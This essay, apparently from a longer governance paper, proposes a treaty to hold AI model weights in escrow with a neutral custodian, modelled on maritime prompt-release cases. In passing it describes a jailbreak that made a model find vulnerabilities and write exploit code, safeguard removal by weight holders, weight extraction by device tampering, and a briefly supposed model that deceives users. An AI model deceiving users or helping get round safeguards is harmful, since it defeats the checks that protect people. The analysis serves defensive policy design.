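A state that releases a detained ship keeps a bond, and its patrols can arrest the ship again if it returns to poach. A release of model weights cannot be reliably reversed, because a recipient that turned out to have no valid claim could return the drive and delete its files but could not prove that nobody had kept a copy.

Whoever holds a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Much of the difference between Fable 5, the public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, lies in classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They run alongside the model, so a holder of the weights could leave them out. Fable 5 was also trained to refuse some requests, but a holder could retrain it. A treaty that put only the "safe" public model in escrow would therefore come close to putting the restricted one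 in escrow too.

The developer would also lose the ability to fix mistakes on its own. In June, Anthropic responded to the government's concern by training a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases and installing it on its own servers. It would have needed a foreign government's help to do the same for a copy on that government's computers.

Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might extract a powerful model by compromising a single device, whereas getting round limits on AI development would mean compromising many chips. Among other checks, they suggest closely examining one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this check would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of them, but if only one device had been altered, the chance of finding it would be 0.1 percent. Other safeguards, such as testing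 every security processor, would improve the odds, but nobody could reverse the damage once the weights had leaked.

The custodian could avoid much of this by keeping the weights and running the model for the recipient. The recipient would get back roughly what it had lost, and the custodian could switch the service off if a later ruling went against the recipient. This resembles Patell and Guest's suggestion of chips that sit in one country while another uses them. But the custodian would have to run a large data centre with its own security staff, a far bigger job than the Registrar's. It would also become a second supplier that could fail or come under political pressure.

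### How certain the judges would need to be

The simple numerical model below illustrates the effect of the bond. It does not come from a published source, and its figures are invented.

Suppose that wrongly refusing a release causes harm D, and that wrongly granting one causes harm W. A bond covers part of W, called b. If p is the probability that the claim is sound, refusing it has an expected cost of p × D, because the refusal is a mistake only when the claim is sound. Granting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (W − b). Release is the better choice when the first cost is larger, which happens when

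p > (W − b) / (W − b + D)

| Case | W | D | b | Certainty needed with the bond | Certainty needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat | 10 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 77% |
| Weights handed over | 100 | 20 | 10 | 82% | 83% |
| Custodian runs the model | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 60% |

The bond covers 9 of the 10 units the detaining state could lose on the fishing boat, so judges can sensibly release the boat even if they think the claim is more likely to fail than succeed. This is the best justification for the low standard of proof in the first *Saiga* case. If the bond covered the whole loss, any claim with some chance of being right would be enough to justify release.

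Handing over weights differs from releasing a ship because the possible harm is far greater than any bond a state is likely to post. In the example, a bond of 10 lowers the required certainty by less than two percentage points. Lowering it to the fishing boat's 25 percent would take a bond of about 93. Letting the custodian run the model lowers the required certainty much more than a bond of 10 does, because it reduces the harm itself. The judges would then need only about an even chance that the claim was sound.

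A tribunal could not calculate W for an AI model with any confidence, because real harms are hard to quantify. The formula also assumes that b is paid to whoever suffered the harm. A bond for a fishing boat goes to the detaining state, which would otherwise lose its security and is usually the right party to receive the money. If someone used leaked weights to attack hospitals in a dozen countries, the provider state would collect the bond and the hospitals might get nothing.

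The earlier suggestion that loss of access should justify a release, whatever the provider's reasons, also looks riskier now. If the provider had withdrawn a model because it was dangerous, a legally correct release would still cause harm. Judges can safely ignore the provider's reasons only if they can reverse the release later, which is another argument for keeping the weights with the custodian.

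### A deposit that loses value

A ship is much the same after a month in port, although its cargo may spoil. AI models lose their advantage faster. Anthropic gave its first Glasswing partners a preview of Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. When ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September, version 5.1 already existed but the agency did not have it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A custodian whose only deposit arrived in April would have held an old model by the date of the cutoff.

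Finke puts the American lead over China in AI models at around seven months. On that estimate, a 30-day case would use up about a seventh of the lead. The recipient would also receive no updates afterwards, so it would fall further behind each month of a long cutoff, even if it won the case.

The recipient's loss also depends on what it can use instead. Some Chinese developers publish their weights, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On a set of 41 flaws in a web browser component, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers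 would see a smaller difference. A government cut off from the best models in mid-2026 would thus have lost a good deal, but it would still have had a capable model to use.

Ageing also makes a release less dangerous, because once anyone can download a model of similar ability, a leaked copy adds little to what attackers already have. Both D and W fall, and the certainty the judges need depends on which falls faster. Provider states might therefore find it easier to put last year's model in escrow than this year's. An older model would help a tax office that needs its software to keep working, but it would be much less useful for cyber defence, where the newest models find flaws that older ones miss.

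Weights are also useless without enough computers to run them, whereas a ship can usually sail away under its own power. A recipient state would need a supply of advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their export since 2022. A provider could therefore weaken the escrow without touching the weights.

### Technical facts and secret reasons

The June dispute was about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, described this as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and the vulnerabilities minor.

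Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its account is specific enough for others to check, and the department withdrew the controls soon afterwards.

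Judges who usually hear two days of argument would struggle with such a dispute, because the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. A treaty tribunal that had to rule in June would have had to choose a standard and apply it in the same month.

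Some facts about models are easier to establish than facts at sea. Nobody could go back and watch where the *Monte Confurco* caught its toothfish, but a neutral laboratory can give eight models the same prompt and compare the answers. The custodian would already have a copy of the disputed model to test. A standing panel of experts could run such tests within the judges' timetable. Finke, writing about when states should relax limits on AI development, warns that governments may see an expert council as a threat to their sovereignty, particularly if its view of the risks differs from theirs. They would probably accept a panel more readily if it answered only narrow questions, such as whether weaker models can perform the same task as the disputed one, and left the ruling to the judges.

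Secrecy is a harder problem than complexity. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A provider state that would not put its evidence in writing for its own company is unlikely to send it to foreign judges. In the ship cases, the detaining state was usually prosecuting someone and had to file charges and an inspection report in its own courts, which gave the Tribunal documents to examine.

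A tribunal could test part of a security claim without seeing secrets. One legal ground for the June order was the risk from military intelligence services in a few named countries, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Mayer Brown calls that breadth unprecedented. The department might have answered that any foreign user could pass on the model's output, or that a narrower order would have taken too long to draft. Judges could at least require such an answer and treat a refusal as a reason to doubt the claim. How far they should go is a political choice for the treaty's drafters, because the provider state would give up its usual right to be the only judge of its own security.

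### Getting the provider to agree

Escrow cannot begin without the provider state's cooperation, and that state may have the most control at the first deposit. Sending weights to a custodian abroad is much more clearly an export than letting a foreigner use a model over the internet. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control law. A January 2025 rule placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration rescinded it that May, but the underlying statute remains. Keeping the copy in the provider state's territory would avoid the export, but that state could then seize it.

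The provider would therefore have to license the deposit and any later release together, on terms it could not revoke after a dispute. This would bind the provider in advance, as ratifying the Convention binds a state to the prompt release procedure. Lutnick's letter shows the risk of revocable permission, because it restored access but reserved the power to remove it again.

It is less clear why a provider would agree. Many of the states that negotiated the Convention had both a coast to police and ships abroad to protect, so they could expect prompt release to help them as well as hurt them. States do not have similarly mixed interests in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski count only two producer states in practice, the United States and China, which together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. Neither expects to need the other's models released from escrow.

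The best argument for persuading a provider to accept escrow is probably commercial. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though Europe was allied with Washington. A provider that wants allies to keep buying its models may decide that it would rather offer a credible escrow than lose them as customers. The GPS case also suggests that providers don't always reach this conclusion in time to keep their customers from building alternatives.

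A state can also withdraw its consent. Finke suggests that states should be able to leave an agreement limiting AI after four months' notice, which is short for a treaty but reflects how quickly someone can build a large data centre. An escrow treaty with the same notice period would let a provider announce its departure, wait four months and then lawfully cut off access. To be useful to recipients, the treaty would have to keep existing deposits in escrow after a provider leaves, for at least as long as the models are worth having.

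## A release procedure for escrowed weights, worked through day by day

Even after a provider state has deposited weights with a custodian and agreed to leave them there, the treaty needs a way to decide when a recipient may use them. The procedure below is an original design, and its time limits are invented. It follows Article 292, with changes where the ship cases went badly. In June 2026 it could have restored a limited service in three days, provided the custodian already held the new model. Under the Tribunal's own time limits, a ruling could have come as late as two weeks after Fable 5 had returned.

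### Nine clauses

| Clause | Suggested rule | What it does with Article 292 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A state accepts the procedure by joining the treaty and cannot opt out. Leaving does not affect pending cases or existing deposits. | Copies the advance consent and removes the doubt about opt-outs |
| Forum | One standing panel hears every case, from the first day. | Keeps the default forum but drops the ten-day wait |
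| Applicant | The recipient state applies through an office it has named in advance, or authorises someone else to apply. | Copies the rule on authorisation |
| Question | Did the recipient lose promised access, and did the provider fail to restore it within 72 hours? | Copies the single question but covers every kind of cutoff |
| Merits | A slower case decides whether the cutoff was justified and who owes compensation. | Copies the separation |
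| Security | The treaty fixes the recipient's payments and its undertakings about use. | Replaces the undefined "reasonable" bond and allows non-financial conditions |
| Panel | Five judges sit with technical experts whom the member states have already appointed. | Uses a small bench without needing the other side's agreement |
| Execution | The custodian must obey the panel's order and needs nothing from the provider state. | Ends the reliance on the losing state to carry out the ruling |
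| Freeze | Once a claim arrives, nobody may delete, alter or replace the deposited copy. | Closes the gap that let Equatorial Guinea give away the *Heroic Idun* |

How well the consent clause works depends on how easily a state can leave the treaty. Finke suggests four months' notice for a treaty limiting AI, which is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier survey. The one year's notice in the Convention would suit an escrow better. Omitting an exit clause would make leaving harder still, because general treaty law usually doesn't let a state leave a treaty without one, but governments might then not join. Finke expects them to want a plausible way out of any AI agreement. For the recipient, the length of the notice matters less than the rule that deposits stay in place after a state leaves.

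The judges need a definition of access. The order of 12 June took only two models offline, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that customers could still use all the others. A provider state could argue that customers had lost a product but still had access to AI. To rule out this argument, the treaty could list the public services that depend on a model and set a test for each, such as summarising hospital records to an agreed accuracy. The provider could then remedy a cutoff by supplying any model that passed. This would probably settle many disputes, because an older model is good enough for most office work.

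Some users can also lose access while others keep it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that several early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept a preview version. Two weeks later, American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026). The judges should therefore ask whether the recipient's listed services work again, not whether the model is running somewhere. The 72 hours should cover all lost service in any 30-day period, or a provider could restore the service after 71 hours and cut it off again the next day.

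The custodian could gather most of the evidence itself. It would send test requests to the live service every few minutes, from several networks in the recipient state, and keep a signed log of the answers. This would give the judges a neutral record of when access stopped. The tribunal had no such record of the pursuit of the *Saiga*.

The Tribunal can appoint experts, who sit with the judges but have no vote. Under its Rules, a party should normally ask for them before the written stage closes, and the president must consult both sides before proposing names. In a prompt release case the written stage can end four days before the hearing, which leaves almost no time to find experts. The AI panel's experts would therefore need to be appointed before any dispute, with security clearances and a laboratory. Two alternate judges and a quorum of three, as in the Tribunal's five-judge chamber,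 would keep the panel working if a judge fell ill.

Security would consist mostly of the recipient's promises to use the model only for the listed services, not to try to extract the weights, and to let the custodian inspect its systems. The recipient would also pay the usual price of the service into an account the custodian holds for the developer, so that the developer, a private company, would not lose income because of its government's decision.

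The panel's order would bind both states on the day the judges read it out, as the Tribunal's judgments do. The custodian would check only that the order was genuine, as the Tribunal's Registrar does with a demand for payment.

The freeze must cover replacement as well as deletion, because a provider expecting a dispute might send a crippled "update". The custodian should keep each new version beside the old one and, before accepting any deposit, compare its answers with those of the live service. In light of the *Tomimaru* case, the treaty should also state that a change in the copy's ownership does not end a claim. The provider could end the claim for release only by restoring access to the recipient's listed services.

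### Three remedies, from the easiest to undo to the hardest

| Remedy | Who runs the model | Standard of proof | If the ruling was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored remote service | The developer | The claim is plausible | The developer switches the service off |
| Use on the custodian's machines | The custodian | The claim is more likely right than wrong | The custodian ends the service and still has the weights |
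| Handover of the weights | The recipient state | The judges are nearly certain | Nobody can recover every copy |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a plan for an AI partnership among American allies, proposes something close to the first two. Users in member states would either connect directly to a frontier model or go through a licensed organisation in their own country that holds a copy. The plan would use these methods for everyday supply, whereas the escrow would use them after a cutoff.

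The standard of proof rises with the harm a mistake could do. In the invented example in the previous section, the judges needed to be about 50 percent sure before letting the custodian run the model, and about 82 percent sure before handing over the weights. Restoring the developer's own service is easier to justify, because the developer's safeguards stay in place. The dissenters in the first *Saiga* case objected to a "plausible" standard partly because no court would look at the release question again. The AI panel could address this objection by allowing a quick review. The Tribunal's Rules already let a party ask the full bench, within 15 days, to review interim measures ordered by the five-judge chamber.

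The first two remedies can work without the provider state's help if no single party controls the decryption key. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) describes this method, threshold decryption. The key consists of n shares, and at least t of the holders must cooperate to decrypt. Each holder does its part of the calculation separately, so nobody has to assemble the whole key.

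Suppose the deposit has five shares, any three of which can open it. The provider state, the recipient state and three custodial offices in different countries each hold one. If the provider refuses to cooperate, the other four can still open the deposit, even if one office is also unavailable. The recipient would have to win over two offices to steal the weights. With n shares and a threshold of t, a party holding k shares can open the deposit alone if k ≥ t, and can block everyone else if k > n − t. The treaty should give no party enough shares to do either.

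The custodian should also use a new key for each model. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) examines what a leaked shared key is worth to a group that sells it. In a series of sealed auctions, a leak exposes the bids in every later auction that uses the same key. In elections, a leak also exposes past ballots, because officials never publish them. Model weights are also meant to stay secret, so a leak of a reused key would put every earlier deposit at risk.

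For the first remedy, the developer would run part of its normal service in a data centre outside the provider state, on chips that need a fresh licence every few days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes such licences as a way to halt dangerous AI training, since a chip stops or slows down when its licence runs out. An escrow would instead use them to keep a service going. Any three of the five share holders could renew the licence, so the provider state could not end the service just by refusing to renew it.

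The developer's staff would still have to operate the servers, and their government could forbid them to. If the service is not restored within 48 hours of an order, the custodian should start running the model itself, provided the judges have found the claim more likely right than wrong.

"Model locking" would make this second remedy safer. As Al Ramiah and colleagues describe it, the technique keeps weights encrypted except on authorised chips and can require several parties to approve any wider release. The custodian would own those chips. They cite an estimate that model locking needs one to five more years of research, so an early treaty would have to rely more on guards, inspections and ordinary encryption.

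Aarne and Petrie describe a similar arrangement in which other states can use a shared model privately but cannot extract it, and the state that shared it cannot take it back. They warn that a bloc designing the licensing system could leave flaws in it and later use them to restrict another bloc's chips. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so independent engineers would have to examine the design before the custodian relied on it.

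The custodian could split the model as well as the key. In *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), each participant holds only some of the weights and passes its intermediate results to the next. Because a thief might collect the parts one at a time, the scheme keeps changing them so that parts taken at different moments do not form a usable model. Parts from the same moment still work together exactly as the original did. The custodian's three offices could each hold one part, but unless they kept spare copies, the model would stop if a single office closed. The split key still works with an office missing.

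A harder problem is that a recipient will not want the custodian to read its hospital records or details of the weaknesses in its networks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses confidential inference, in which the company hosting a model sees neither the weights nor what users type. But hiding requests from the custodian would also prevent it from spotting misuse. Anthropic requires Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for attacks on its safeguards. The custodian could instead run the developer's classifiers inside the sealed system and receive only their alerts, while auditors checked that nobody had changed the settings. This would catch misuse that the classifiers recognise but probably miss some that a human investigator would notice.

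Handover would give up all of these controls, along with the developer's power to investigate abuse or withdraw the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. The panel should therefore order handover only if four conditions are met:

- the cutoff has lasted at least 90 days;
- the custodian cannot provide the service;
- the judges are nearly certain that the claim is sound;
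- anyone can already download a model with similar dangerous abilities.

The last condition would restrict handovers to ageing models. That is probably the most a provider state would accept, and it would still protect a tax office whose software had to keep running.

### The clock in June 2026

The US order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, which was 11.21 p.m. in Hamburg. A recipient would have gained nothing by filing in the 39 minutes left that day, because the Tribunal would have counted from Monday 15 June for any application that arrived over the weekend.

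The fifteenth day from then is 29 June, the latest the hearing could have opened. The provider's written response would have been due by 25 June. If each side took one day, the hearing would have closed on 30 June and the judges would have had until 14 July to rule. A recipient that first waited ten days to agree on a forum would have filed on 22 June. The hearing could then have opened as late as 7 July, and judgment would have been due by 22 July.

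Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, and ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported the end of the ban the same day. The table compares 1 July with five possible timetables. The last two assume that the recipient sent its claim on 12 June.

| Timetable | Hearing opens by | Result by | Compared with 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
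| Tribunal's limits, filed 12 June | 29 June | Ruling, 14 July | 13 days late |
| Tribunal's limits, filed 22 June | 7 July | Ruling, 22 July | 21 days late |
| Tribunal's fastest actual pace, filed 12 June | – | Ruling, 3 July | 2 days late |
| Suggested 14-day clock | 22 June | Ruling, 26 June | 5 days early |
| Automatic interim service | None needed | Service, 15 June | 16 days early |

Under the 14-day timetable, the provider would give brief written reasons within 24 hours of the cutoff and a full response by 19 June. The judges would hear both sides on 22 and 23 June and rule on the first two remedies by 26 June. Seven days is a short time to prepare a defence. France had eight in the *Camouco* case and did not have to give reasons on the first day. Guinea's experience suggests that a much shorter timetable would probably lead to requests for more time.

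Even this timetable would have saved only five of the 19 days. Automatic interim service, a restricted form of the second remedy, would have saved about 16 because it does not wait for a hearing. The custodian would have started running the model for the recipient's listed services when the 72-hour restoration period ended, at 5.21 p.m. in Washington on Monday 15 June. Because this service begins without a ruling, the treaty should allow it only when the custodian's own log records the loss of access, and should end it after 14 days unless the judges extend it. The president of the panel could stop it sooner in an emergency.

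Interim service requires machines that are ready to start. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold. Keeping enough chips idle for years would be expensive, so the custodian could rent them out on condition that customers give them up within a day when a claim arrives.

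The June case also shows a problem that a faster court could not fix. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order. Unless the treaty required a deposit by the day of release, the custodian would have held only older models, which customers could still get from Anthropic. Few public services could have come to depend on the new model in three days. Using these dates is a fair way to test the timetable, but it probably overstates how much an escrow would have helped that week.

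A July ruling would not have been too late for Anthropic's foreign partners, who were still waiting for Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency gained access only by September. Constantin reports that the June order cut the agency off, although its access may not have been confirmed by then. A July ruling would still have been useful to the agency if a treaty had promised it access.

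### A disputed safety suspension

Suppose the provider state says, as the United States did in June, that it withdrew the model because someone had found a way around its safeguards. Under the suggested procedure, it could file a safety objection with its first written reasons. The objection would narrow the interim service without stopping the case. The custodian would block the disputed kind of request or pass it to an older model, as Anthropic now does when its classifiers block a request to Fable 5. A hospital could go on summarising records, and nobody could use the service to write attack code. But the blocked requests might be the ones a cyber defence agency needed most.

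The panel's experts would then decide only whether the technique lets people do something dangerous that they could not do with models still on sale. With its own copy of Fable 5, the panel could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models before the hearing on 22 June. If the experts found no added danger, the custodian would lift the block; if they found some, it would stay until the merits case ended.

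The experts would need to see the technique. Since Anthropic had received only verbal evidence by the evening of 12 June, a treaty panel might have received nothing. The provider should be able to show secret material to the cleared experts alone, but the judges should give no weight to evidence it withholds even from them. Some warnings come from spies whom a government cannot risk exposing. Under this rule, a provider in that position would have to accept a service it believed to be dangerous, at least until the slower case.

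The procedure works less well when the danger is not confined to one kind of request. If the provider had evidence that a model was deceiving its users, no filter would make the service safe. The president would have to stop the interim service, and the recipient would get an older model at best. Provider states would learn to describe their concerns in these broad terms, much as a coastal state might relabel a fisheries arrest. Requiring specific evidence would limit this, but the judges would again have to examine part of the merits in a hurry.

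The suggested rules also create a political difficulty. In June, American customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, but under these rules foreign hospitals could have been using it while American ones could not. A provider state would probably insist on an exception for models it withdraws from its own citizens. A reasonable compromise would be that, for the first 30 days of such a withdrawal, the recipient gets only the best model still on sale. If that exception had applied in June, the escrow would have added nothing.

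### A provider state that does not appear

Russia stayed away from the *Arctic Sunrise* hearing and still held the ship for 196 days after the order. A provider state that ignored the AI panel would have less to gain. The custodian would already have the weights and a log showing the loss of access, and three share holders could open the weights without the provider. The provider would mainly lose its chance to raise a safety objection.

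The judges would still have to check that the evidence supported the claim. The log might be enough for the first two remedies. Before ordering a handover, they should appoint an independent lawyer to argue the provider's side, because a handover can't be undone and they shouldn't order one after hearing only one side. Refusing handover whenever the provider was absent would be simpler, but it would reward the provider for staying away.

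An absent provider could still hurt the custodian by forbidding chip companies to repair the custodian's machines, putting sanctions on its staff or bank, or withholding new models. The treaty could reduce the first two risks by spreading machines, spare parts and money across several countries, but it could not make an unwilling state deposit its next model. The recipient would therefore be well protected for the first few months, which might be long enough to move its services to another supplier, and steadily less protected after that.

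### A false claim made to obtain weights

Suppose the service is working normally, but a recipient wants the weights, perhaps to remove the safeguards or copy the design. It blocks the developer's servers at its own border and reports a cutoff. The custodian's tests from inside the country would also fail, so the log would match the false report. Tests from neighbouring countries would help but not settle the matter, because a provider can cut off one country while still serving its neighbours.

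The 72-hour period is the better defence because it gives a provider that wants to supply the service time to offer it through a different connection, such as a satellite link or a terminal in its own embassy, with the custodian watching. If the recipient refused to try it, the judges could infer that its claim was not genuine. The claim would usually fail before interim service began.

If the deception succeeded, the recipient would at first get a restricted version of a service it already had, and the weights would stay with the custodian. The Tribunal's Rules let a party reopen a judgment within six months of discovering a decisive fact it could not have known earlier. The same rule would work here, because the custodian could stop the service the day the fraud was discovered. The recipient should then lose its security and its right to interim service in future disputes.

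A recipient trying to get the weights by deception would have to keep it up for 90 days, satisfy judges who wanted near certainty, and show that the custodian could not provide the service. The last requirement gives the recipient an incentive to sabotage the custodian's data centre, so after an unexplained attack the panel should refuse handover and order the custodian to restart the service elsewhere.

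A recipient could also provoke a real cutoff. If its intelligence service used the model to attack the provider's networks, the developer would close the accounts, and the log would correctly show that they had stopped working. The treaty should let a developer ban individual accounts for misuse without it counting as a cutoff, as long as the listed public services keep running. If the attackers had used a hospital's account, the developer could close it and open a new one for the hospital within the 72 hours.
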